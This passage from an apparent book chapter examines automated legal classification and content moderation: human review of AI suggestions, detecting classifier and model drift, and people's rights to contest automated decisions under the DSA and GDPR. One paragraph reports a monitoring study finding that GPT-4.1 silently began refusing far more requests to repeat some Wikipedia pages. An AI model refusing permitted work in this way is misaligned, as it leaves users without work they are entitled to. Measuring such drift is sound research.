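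From 2015, the British Home Office used software that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and officers examined the red ones more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove went to court, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality and that its past results influenced its later ratings. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before the court had heard the case.

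Invented numbers can illustrate the feedback problem. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries are ineligible, and officers catch 90% of them in a close examination and 50% in a quick one. If the tool rates the first country red and the second green, the records will show refusal rates of 9% and 5%, and the first country will look nearly twice as risky. A model that learns from those records will keep rating it red. The Home Office could have tested for this by giving a random sample of green applications the full examination, the same remedy as for unread documents.

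Officers did make the decision on every application. But the chief inspector of borders had warned in 2017 that the rating might become the decision in practice, and an officer who sees a red label has been told what to expect. (Whether the law treats such a score as the decision is a matter for the section on contesting results.)

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff assess the risks of new features, for example to privacy or to children. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant answer. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But the software has to pick out the complicated cases using answers from a team that wants to launch its feature, and the team won't mention risks it hasn't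 thought of. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them.

Meta has since done the same with content moderation, where there is more evidence. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the result was "a mess". They said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams had shrunk to half their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content, and find 10% more actual violations.

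Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's averages can hide worse results in smaller languages. The employees also complain that users now find it harder to reach somebody who can fix a mistake. If the people who would have handled difficult cases have left, nobody can review the ones a classifier correctly identifies.

### When reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Sending a case to a person only helps if the person sometimes disagrees with the software, and there is good evidence that people can. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff followed the score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score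 against the details of the call and the family's records.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested a design that puts the evidence next to the AI's suggestion. When someone sued by a debt collector doesn't respond, a court can give the collector a default judgment, but only if the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

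They built an assistant that marks whether each requirement is met and quotes the passage it relies on. Then 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, and half of the students used the assistant. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. For the date of the last payment, which determines whether the claim is too old, the unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and the assisted students 88%.

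The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on questions that unaided students answered correctly. The assistant alone was slightly more accurate than the assisted students at judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. Students had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might check less. The result is still encouraging, though I suspect the type of question explains much of it. Checking a quoted date takes seconds, while finding it in 55 pages takes minutes. A reviewer can't check a judgment such as "this incites hatred" just by clicking on a quotation.

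### One suggested provision or arguments for several

The 450-person experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues covers that harder kind of question. One assisted group saw a single suggested provision, and the other saw arguments for and against several. Each person in both groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

The researchers deliberately included three kinds of wrong suggestion. For a post that belonged under section 130, a near miss would be section 111, an overly broad suggestion would be section 166 on defaming religions, and an irrelevant one would be section 201a on intimate photographs. In these cases, the group that saw arguments for and against found the strongest arguments on the side of the wrong provision.

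| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right provision when the advice was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Chose the right provision when the advice was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe action, such as removal, after overly broad advice | 81.5% | 91.7% |

Near-miss advice did the most damage, and the arguments for and against helped most in those cases. The arguments helped less when the advice was irrelevant, because people tended to notice that anyway. The damage from near misses is a problem for triage, since a good classifier's remaining mistakes are mostly near misses.

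The better design depends on how often the software is right. If we take the first two rows at face value, the single suggestion produces more correct answers overall when the software is right more than about 86% of the time, and showing arguments produces more below that. This threshold is rough because the difference between 87% and 82% could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing arguments only in uncertain or risky cases, such as when the model's confidence is low. A pipeline that already sorts cases by score could do that easily if the scores are calibrated.

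With the arguments, people took about 16% longer, and a moderation team that slowed down by that much would need about 16% more staff. They also chose severe actions somewhat more often after overly broad advice, although with only 102 people in that comparison, the difference could again be chance. Picking the right provision apparently doesn't make people more restrained in choosing what to do with the post.

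Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote, either. Two raters scored how well the reasons covered the legal elements, how proportionate and deep the reasoning was, and overall quality. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make reasons worse than those in unaided reports, but the detailed ratings show no reliable difference between any of the groups.

The participants were members of the public with two illegal posts to classify, and the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts. Moderators know the rules better, but they have a queue to clear and may see thousands of correct suggestions before a wrong one. The experiment can't show how attentive they remain after months of this work.

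Another option is to have the person decide first. The Social Security Administration's Insight software, as Engstrom describes it, checks judges' draft decisions on disability claims for errors. Baron and colleagues propose something similar for government records, where a classifier trained on a finished review would flag inconsistent decisions. Reviewers form a view before they see any suggestion, so the software can't influence their first reading. But someone still has to do that reading, so this design improves decisions without reducing the queue.

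## Detecting drift

A precision or recall figure describes a classifier at the time it was measured. The gap between the classifier's output and the correct legal answer can then grow, which engineers call drift. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) separates real drift, where the correct label for the same input changes, from virtual drift, where only the inputs change. If a court rules that "smoked them out" is a call for violence, the correct label for the "vermin" comment may change although nobody has edited the comment. If users start posting a rat and a puff of smoke instead, the meaning of section 130 stays the same, but the classifier has to score pictures it wasn't trained on.

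Drift has five main sources, and each needs its own test:

| What changes | Typical sign | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law | Courts or appeal bodies reverse decisions of a kind they used to uphold | Check the test labels against the law now in force |
| The cases | Users report illegal posts that got low scores | Label a fresh random sample, including low scorers |
| The annotators | A measure jumps just after new training or guidelines | Have them relabel old items without telling them |
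| The model or prompt | Scores or removals jump overnight | Rerun a fixed test set and count the changed outcomes |
| People's behaviour, in response to the classifier | Cases bunch just below a threshold or move to a route nobody checks | Sample just below the threshold and from the unchecked routes |

### When the law changes, the test set goes stale too

In 2014 a Thai court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age lump sum because the statute's list of heirs did not include siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. A classifier trained on the old judgments would still wrongly refuse such claims today, but its accuracy score on a test set built from those judgments would not drop, because the test labels would also reflect the old law.

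In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed. Age explains part of this, because some of the decisions date from the 1930s, but half of the cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years.

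Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the text in force on the day of the decision or today's text, and marked their answers out of 10. Using the wrong text lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule, but not when it had changed only the wording. A team can therefore have a lawyer sort amendments first and relabel test cases only for changes in the rule. Checking that the model cites the right section isn't enough, because an amended section often keeps its number. The problem also affects any high-risk test set labelled before the EU rewrote its definition of "safety component" in July 2026.

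### When the cases change

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on dated Reddit posts. Some words had changed meaning over the period covered, such as "gammon", which went from a kind of ham to a political insult. Most models scored worse on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017, with GPT-4o's F1 falling from 0.76 to 0.60. A model's rank on four standard, undated hate speech tests didn't predict its rank on the dated posts.

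A second experiment replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that meant the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than a tenth of the pairs. A team can easily run a similar test by taking posts it has already labelled, swapping a known slur for the newest code word, and checking whether the classifier still gives the same label.

The fall in F1 from 0.76 to 0.60 is harder to interpret, because F1 also drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model's error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts stay the same.

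### More illegal posts or a worse classifier?

Take the platform from the first section, where users reported 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them illegal, and the classifier flagged 980. Call that January. In June users again report 10,000 comments, but the classifier flags 1,370. Two quite different explanations fit that number:

| | January | June, if more comments are illegal | June, if the classifier has got worse |
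| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal comments | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Illegal comments flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Lawful comments flagged | 180 | 170 | 570 |
| Precision | 82% | 88% | 58% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of lawful comments flagged | 2% | 2% | 6.3% |

In the middle column, the classifier behaves as it did in January and only the base rate has changed. If *b* is the new base rate, then 0.8*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*) = 0.137, so *b* is 15%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this method, which needs no new labels. It works only if illegal comments still look the way they did in January.

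To find out which explanation is right, the team has lawyers label a random sample of 200 of June's flagged comments. About 175 illegal comments would point to the base rate, and about 117 would point to the classifier. Chance can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, much less than the 30-point gap between the two outcomes. The lawyers should also relabel 200 of January's flagged comments, mixed into the same batch. If they no longer label about 163 of those illegal, their own standard has shifted. Measuring recall requires a separate sample of unflagged comments.

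Without new labels, the estimated base rate depends on what is assumed to have stayed the same. If flagged and unflagged comments are still as likely to be illegal as they were in January (82% and 2.2%), the base rate is 13%, not 15%. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that assuming each class has kept the same distribution of scores amplifies an observed change, while assuming that a given score still means the same probability of being illegal dampens it. The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

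The same arithmetic explains most of GPT-4o's decline. Judging by the scores of models that flagged almost nothing, about half of the 2017 posts in the Reddit test were hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 posts were. GPT-4o's 2017 results imply a recall of about 80% and a false-positive rate of about 30%. If both rates had stayed the same, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped to about 0.64. The rest of the decline seems to come from more false positives, not from missed hate. This is a rough reconstruction from published scores, but it suggests that the experiment with new words is better evidence that language change hurts classifiers.

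### When the annotators change

Meta estimates how much violating content people see by having reviewers label a sample of views. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta wrote that the figure "appeared to increase" because the company had changed reviewer training and workflows during the quarter, which affects how reviewers label the sample. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show that people saw more nudity.

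Meta had already attributed a rise in the same figure to better measurement in the second quarter of 2025, stating that views of the violating content hadn't increased. In the third quarter, it attributed increases in nudity and graphic violence on both platforms mainly to reviewer training.

The explanation is plausible, and if the new training is better, the older, lower figures were wrong. But Meta could have tested it by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. If they had found 0.10% there too, that would have shown the content hadn't changed. Without that comparison, some of the increase could be real.

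Individual annotators also drift, sometimes within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs, an easy task, and identifies 18 (under 1%) whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second.

Hidden repeats are a good way to detect drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 items and the other for 67. Drift shows up as changes that mostly go in one direction. The first annotator moved three items into the category "annoying" and four out of it, which is noise. If a lawyer relabels 200 comments and changes 18 from lawful to illegal but only two from illegal to lawful, the lawyer's standard has shifted.

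### When the model or the prompt changes

A team that rents a language model may not know when the supplier alters it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 rented models every hour for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. Their test sends the single letter "x" and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The test costs about 14 cents a year per model, but only about a quarter of the services on one large marketplace return those probabilities. It also doesn't show whether any legal answer has changed.

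Regularly testing a model on the same set of realistic inputs can reveal drift. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of the pages on Israel's global image to refusing 60%, without any announcement. That is only a handful of pages, and a single run can mislead because responses vary. In 100 repeat runs, GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had never refused that page before. OpenAI's dedicated moderation classifier stayed constant between its public updates, which is an argument for using a dedicated classifier.

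Announced updates need testing too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares older and newer versions of models that grade essays. Grading strictness shifted in all five comparisons. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. A platform that upgrades its model but keeps the same threshold may therefore change its legal standard by accident. Rewriting the prompt can have the same effect. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on identical content.

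Suppliers also withdraw models. Jigsaw's Perspective API, which many researchers and publishers use to score toxicity, stops working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its users can't carry their threshold over to a replacement, because a score of 0.8 from another model may mean something else.

Bugs can also cause sudden errors. In late 2025, one briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. A quarterly average would barely show such a spike. If 10% of removals are normally wrong and the number of wrong ones doubles for three days, the quarter's precision falls from 90% to about 89.7%. Only a daily count would show it. But as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains, that count also rises with the volume of removals, even when precision is stable. Meta's report doesn't make clear whether the bug made removals less accurate or more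 numerous.

### TD Bank's unchanged rules

The best-documented case of a classifier that drifted because nobody changed it comes from banking. American banks must report "suspicious" transactions, and large ones find them with software that applies a set of rules, called scenarios, and sends alerts to analysts. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024, describes how the bank ran this software.

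The bank had about 40 scenarios. From at least 2014 to late 2022, it added none, removed at least nine, and made no substantive change to the thresholds of existing ones. Its customers' habits changed in the meantime. In April 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, but it didn't monitor any Zelle activity until March 2020. That August it added Zelle to two scenarios for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle payments at $10,000 over 30 days, so the scenarios covered activity that effectively couldn't happen. The bank also left its list of especially risky countries unchanged after 2013, although it kept updating the longer list it was based on.

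The largest figure in the documents mostly reflects a choice about coverage rather than drift. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software didn't examine 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. By about 2011 the bank had chosen to exclude domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and other types of transaction, and it never systematically reviewed that choice. Many of those payments were low-risk, so the 92% isn't the share of crimes missed. A test of the scenarios' precision would have missed this gap because it would have covered only the transactions the software examined.

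Criminals adapted by seeking out banks with weak controls. Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through TD, had tried many institutions and told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive procedures, so he took most of his money there. Several of the bank's monitoring scenarios for large business cash deposits had been offline since 2011, pending a recalibration that never happened, and hundreds of millions of dollars from two laundering networks passed without alerts. Meta (2026) reports a similar pattern among organised scammers: "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them."

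The standard defence is to examine cases just below each threshold and see how many were suspicious. From 2018 to 2022 the bank did this for only one of its scenarios, mainly because executives expected the compliance budget to stay flat and more alerts would have required more analysts.

### A monitoring procedure

A team can catch most drift with a fixed test set, fresh samples, a version log and a rule for switching the classifier off.

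The team uses the fixed set, say 1,000 posts labeled by lawyers, to test the software on a schedule and before every change of model, prompt or threshold. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions. If an update changes 40 outcomes, the share is 4%, and a lawyer reads those 40 posts. Overall accuracy might not change, because 20 new mistakes and 20 corrections would cancel out.

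To detect drift that the fixed set can't reveal, lawyers label a new sample of posts each month under current law, without seeing the classifier's scores. The sample includes low-scoring posts, posts just below the threshold, posts from any route the classifier skips, and unmarked repeats from earlier months.

The version log ties each rule to its legal source. For the public peace element of section 130, an entry might look like this (the details are invented):

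| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | A post disturbs the public peace only if its target faces a realistic threat of exclusion |
| Legal source | Section 130(1), as one named commentary reads it |
| Last checked | 2 November 2026, by a named lawyer |
| Test posts that depend on it | 38 |
| Software | Model version, prompt version and threshold |

If a court rejects the commentary's interpretation, the team relabels those 38 posts and edits the rule, which in a logic tree means changing one leaf. A log like this would have shown TD Bank that nobody had checked its country list since 2013.

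The team should decide in advance what will trigger withdrawal of the classifier. Some triggers are events, such as an amendment that changes the rule, a higher court's ruling or an unexplained change in the supplier's model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update if it fails set standards. Other triggers are numerical. Suppose a platform wants at least 95% of its automatic removals to be right and checks 200 of them each week. It can withdraw the classifier whenever 17 or more are wrong. At a true precision of 95%, chance alone would cause that about once a year. If precision has slipped to 90%, it would happen in about four weeks out of five.

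The trigger should work without anyone having to read a report. In 2020 a senior TD executive regularly received reports that singled out Sze's accounts. She didn't read them carefully because she assumed colleagues were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. When the trigger fires, the software should stop removing posts automatically and send them to moderators until a named person turns automatic removal back on. A platform that has laid off most of its moderators can only return to an older version of the software or leave the posts up.

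## Letting people contest the result

A team that checks 200 removals a week will notice when precision falls to 90%, but it won't find most of the posts that its software wrongly removed. The people who wrote those posts could point them out if the platform told them about the removal and gave them a way to object. Contestability is an affected person's ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

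### What a challenge needs

Suppose the platform removes the "vermin" comment as incitement against asylum seekers, and the man who wrote it says he meant the town councillors. To have a real chance of getting it back, he needs five things:

| Requirement | In his case | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | A message that the platform removed the comment | He may never find out, especially if the platform only reduced its reach |
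| A reason specific enough to answer | "Section 130, because we read 'them' as the asylum seekers" | He has to guess what to deny |
| Access to the evidence | The comment and the thread around it | He can't show that he was replying to a remark about the council |
| A reviewer with power to change the outcome | Somebody who can restore the comment | The reviewer agrees with him and the comment stays down |
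| Correction of similar cases | A check of other comments removed for the same reason | The next person has to start from the beginning |

A classifier's score doesn't meet the second requirement, because a number like 0.81 doesn't give the commenter a specific reason to dispute, such as a mistaken reading of "them". The logic trees that von Cossel tested would help, because they record an answer for each element of the offence and the platform could tell him which answer he needs to dispute. Even if he succeeded, the comment might stay down, since it could still be an insult or a threat to the councillors. The platform would then have to give him a new reason.

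### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

The DSA covers the first two requirements fairly well on paper. Article 17, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires a host that restricts a post to send its author a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, and any use of software to find the post or decide about it. It must also name the law or house rule that the post broke, explain why, and tell the author how to object. The duty covers demotion as well as deletion, which matters because people can't easily tell when a post has been demoted.

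Article 16 entitles someone who reports a post to be told the decision, how to object and whether automation was used, but not the reasons. The reporter gets reasons only after complaining, because Article 20 requires a "reasoned decision" on each complaint.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. Micro and small companies are exempt from this part of the Act, so someone whose post is removed from a small company's forum gets a statement of reasons but has no right to an internal appeal.

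Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that this doesn't require a person to look at every complaint. They point out that people can supervise a system without examining each case, and that recital 58 calls for human review of complaint "systems". Their reading fits the supervision rule better than the ban on purely automated decisions. The ban applies to the decisions themselves, and a decision that no person has looked at seems to rest solely on automated means.

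If the internal complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body of their choice. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays all the body's fees if it loses. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases. Its decisions aren't binding, but both sides must engage in good faith, and the user can go to court at any stage.

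### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR also gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, whether or not they involve illegal content. Article 22 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect the person "similarly significantly". It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person normally has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Deleting one comment probably isn't significant enough to count, but closing an account that someone relies on for income might be.

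A company could try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and letting another company make the decision. A woman known as OQ challenged this after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the decisions.

The case reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even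 if nobody complains.

The ruling depends on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this finding is what makes the score a decision. The judges gave no percentage, so it's unclear whether the score would still count as a decision if a lender refused 60% of people with low scores. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 400 CVs is an easier case, because the ranking has determined the outcome for the other 370 applicants.

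The test works less well for triage. In the invented visa example, a red rating nearly doubled the chance of refusal, but most people rated red still got a visa, so the rating probably wouldn't count as a decision under SCHUFA. The ruling doesn't bind British courts in any case. Someone harmed by the rating would have to rely on other law, such as the ban on discrimination.

Staff who usually agree with the software may be deferring to it, or the software may usually be right. If its scores are right 95% of the time, careful reviewers should agree with them about 95% of the time. An organisation can tell the difference by adding some test cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many its staff catch.

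### What the company has to explain

The second ruling concerned a woman known as CK. An Austrian operator refused her a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" but refused to say more, citing trade secrets. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and a year of other people's scores for comparison.

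The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires much more explanation than the company gave, but less than the expert called for. CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

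In a hypothetical version of the case, the company might tell CK that she scored 61, needed 65, and would have scored 66 if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She could then check her record and object if she had actually lived there for five years. But the explanation could leave out other factors, such as her age or sex, that might have made as much difference as her address, and a company that chooses which example to give is unlikely to choose one that embarrasses it. A company's account can also contradict what it did, as CK's actual case shows.

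Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. The ruling rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, let trade secrets override the right of access. This arrangement protects both sides reasonably well, but someone refused a €10 phone contract needs a lot of persistence to get that far, as CK's case took years.

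Telling people what would have changed the result works better for a credit score than for a legal category. If the person who wrote the "vermin" comment is told that his score would have been 0.30 without the words "smoked them out", he learns how the software works but not why his comment is incitement. The DSA requires the second explanation, which has to be written in terms of the statute. A language model can draft it, but a person has to check the draft against the law.

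Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that under the European Commission's reform proposal, the Digital Omnibus, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

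### Fifty million reversals

Platforms reverse many moderation decisions when users challenge them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the second half of 2024, TikTok and Meta users challenged 16 million removals and won 35% of the time. A Commission spokesperson gave those figures to rebut claims of censorship, as PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports.

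These figures show that complaining is worthwhile, but they are weak evidence of how well platforms apply the law, because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions.

The same limit applies to Appeals Centre Europe, the busiest out-of-court body for which detailed figures exist. According to its *Transparency Report*, the centre received over 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It examines whether a platform followed its own policies and doesn't accept disputes about whether content is illegal. If somebody reports the "vermin" comment under section 130 and the platform leaves it up, the centre can decide whether the comment breaks the platform's hate speech rules, but not whether it is a crime.

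The centre made 10,285 decisions in that year:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Received no content and decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Where reviewers looked at the content, they overturned 59% of decisions. The rate was 52% for removals and 63% for reported posts that platforms had left up. It was highest, at 80%, for suspected scams left up, though that figure covers only 45 cases.

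Headlines can easily mix these groups. Counting default decisions as reversals raises the centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the centre's previous figures showed over three-quarters of decisions overturned, a share that included cases where the platform sent nothing. A default decision contains no judgment about the post, so the overturn rate could have been anywhere between 17% and 88% if the centre had been able to review everything.

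The centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which also administers the board that Meta created and funded. This doesn't seem to have made it lenient towards Meta, since it overturned 71% of Instagram's decisions to leave content up, a higher share than for any other platform. The centre could instead be biased towards users, because they choose which body to go to and one that often sides with them should attract more cases. The DSA requires certified bodies to be independent and forbids them to link members' pay to outcomes, but it can't entirely remove the incentive to side with users.

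### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake, and users of Meta and TikTok won 35% of their appeals. Both figures could be right, because people whose posts were wrongly removed have more reason to appeal. If they are five times as likely to appeal as people whose posts were rightly removed, and 10% of removals are wrong, then about 36% of appeals will be about wrong removals.

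The reversal rate can even rank two classifiers the wrong way round. In this invented example, two platforms each remove 100,000 posts a month:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts wrongly removed | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals over wrongly removed posts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Appeals over rightly removed posts | 1,800 | 700 |
| Removals reversed | 990 | 150 |
| Reversal rate | 35% | 15% |
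| Wrongly removed posts that stay down | 9,100 | 29,850 |

Platform A's classifier makes a third as many mistakes as Platform B's, but A's reversal rate is more than twice as high. A has an easy appeal form, and its reviewers restore 90% of the wrongly removed posts they see, along with 5% of the correctly removed ones. B hides its form, so only 1% of people use it, and its reviewers restore only half of the wrongly removed posts they see. A regulator who treated a lower reversal rate as better would wrongly rank B above A. Even at A, over nine-tenths of the wrongly removed posts stay down because their authors never appealed.

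The 165 million challenged decisions include some made by software and some made by people, so the 30% can't be the error rate of either. Platforms also reverse decisions for reasons other than error, such as a change in their rules.

The overturn rate also depends on who chooses the disputes. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed roughly 2,160 cases about posts that platforms had left up, and more than 1,000 of them came from three civil society groups that work on hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. The groups picked posts they believed broke the rules, and the centre overturned the platform in 68% of their cases. It did so in about 58% of the other cases, so the groups raised the average, but the centre also overturned most of the decisions that others disputed.

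A random sample avoids most of this. If Platform A and Platform B each had experts review 500 random removals, the experts would find about 50 mistakes at A and 150 at B, regardless of how many people had complained.

### Obstacles, and what the platforms answer

Most of the default decisions concern suspended accounts. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, because it can't judge the suspension without seeing that post. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. When the platform doesn't supply it, the third requirement isn't met, and the decision in the user's favour usually gives them nothing they can use.

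According to the centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed would be enough, and sometimes they send only the user's profile text. The centre says they also argue in some cases that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content, which it considers wrong. Some platforms may have nothing left to send if they have deleted a suspended account's posts, but a company that wants to defend a suspension could keep the post that caused it.

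*Rights without reach* describes a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts to five platforms, after lawyers had judged each one very likely illegal. Platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid filed 134 complaints about refusals, and the share that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. After every remedy HateAid tried, 57% of the posts were gone.

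The sample isn't representative, as HateAid acknowledges, and its own lawyers supplied the reference labels. Its descriptions of the forms are more useful than its percentages, because anyone can check them:

- Facebook required five clicks to report a threat as a breach of its rules and at least fifteen to report it as illegal.
- TikTok limited the explanation to 400 characters and sent confirmations without a reference number, so a person with several open reports couldn't tell them apart.
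- YouTube had no internal complaint procedure for reported comments.

Appeals Centre Europe reports that YouTube considers comments to be outside the scope of the DSA. That is hard to reconcile with Article 20, which covers any information that users provide. Whether a user reports content under a platform's house rules or under Article 16 also matters, because HateAid found that platforms treat house-rule reports as falling outside that article's duties.

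HateAid also suspects that platforms use automation without saying so. In 2024, TikTok decided 76% of its complaints after exactly 30 minutes, and none of the replies mentioned software. X decided 88% of complaints within an hour. According to TikTok's transparency report, software first checks reports of illegal content against the platform's own rules, and if it finds no breach, a person looks at the legal question. X states that humans oversee all reports and complaints. The timing suggests automation but doesn't prove it, because a platform that sends out its moderators' decisions in batches every half hour would produce the same pattern.

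Settlement bodies cause delays too. HateAid took 50 cases to four of them, and half had no decision after 90 days. The Maltese body ADROIT decided none of its eleven cases, and the Austrian regulator RTR decided one of fourteen. But the German body User Rights, which does examine whether content is illegal, found it illegal in every case it closed, and 73% of that content came down. Across all four bodies, platforms had complied in about two-thirds of the cases where a post was found illegal.

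Platforms complied far less often with the decisions on the three civil society groups' disputes. Appeals Centre Europe sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 such decisions and knows of only a handful that they carried out. The platforms rejected the rest or didn't reply. The decisions aren't binding, so platforms are entitled to disagree, but ignoring hundreds looks like a breach of the duty to engage in good faith.

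### Correcting more than one case

Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a decision after a justified complaint, but doesn't require it to restore other people's posts that the same software removed for the same reason. Reversing decisions one at a time left the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's bank of forbidden images despite repeated successful appeals.

A platform could use each successful appeal to look for similar mistakes:

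1. A second reviewer confirms the reversal, because a mistake at this point will spread.
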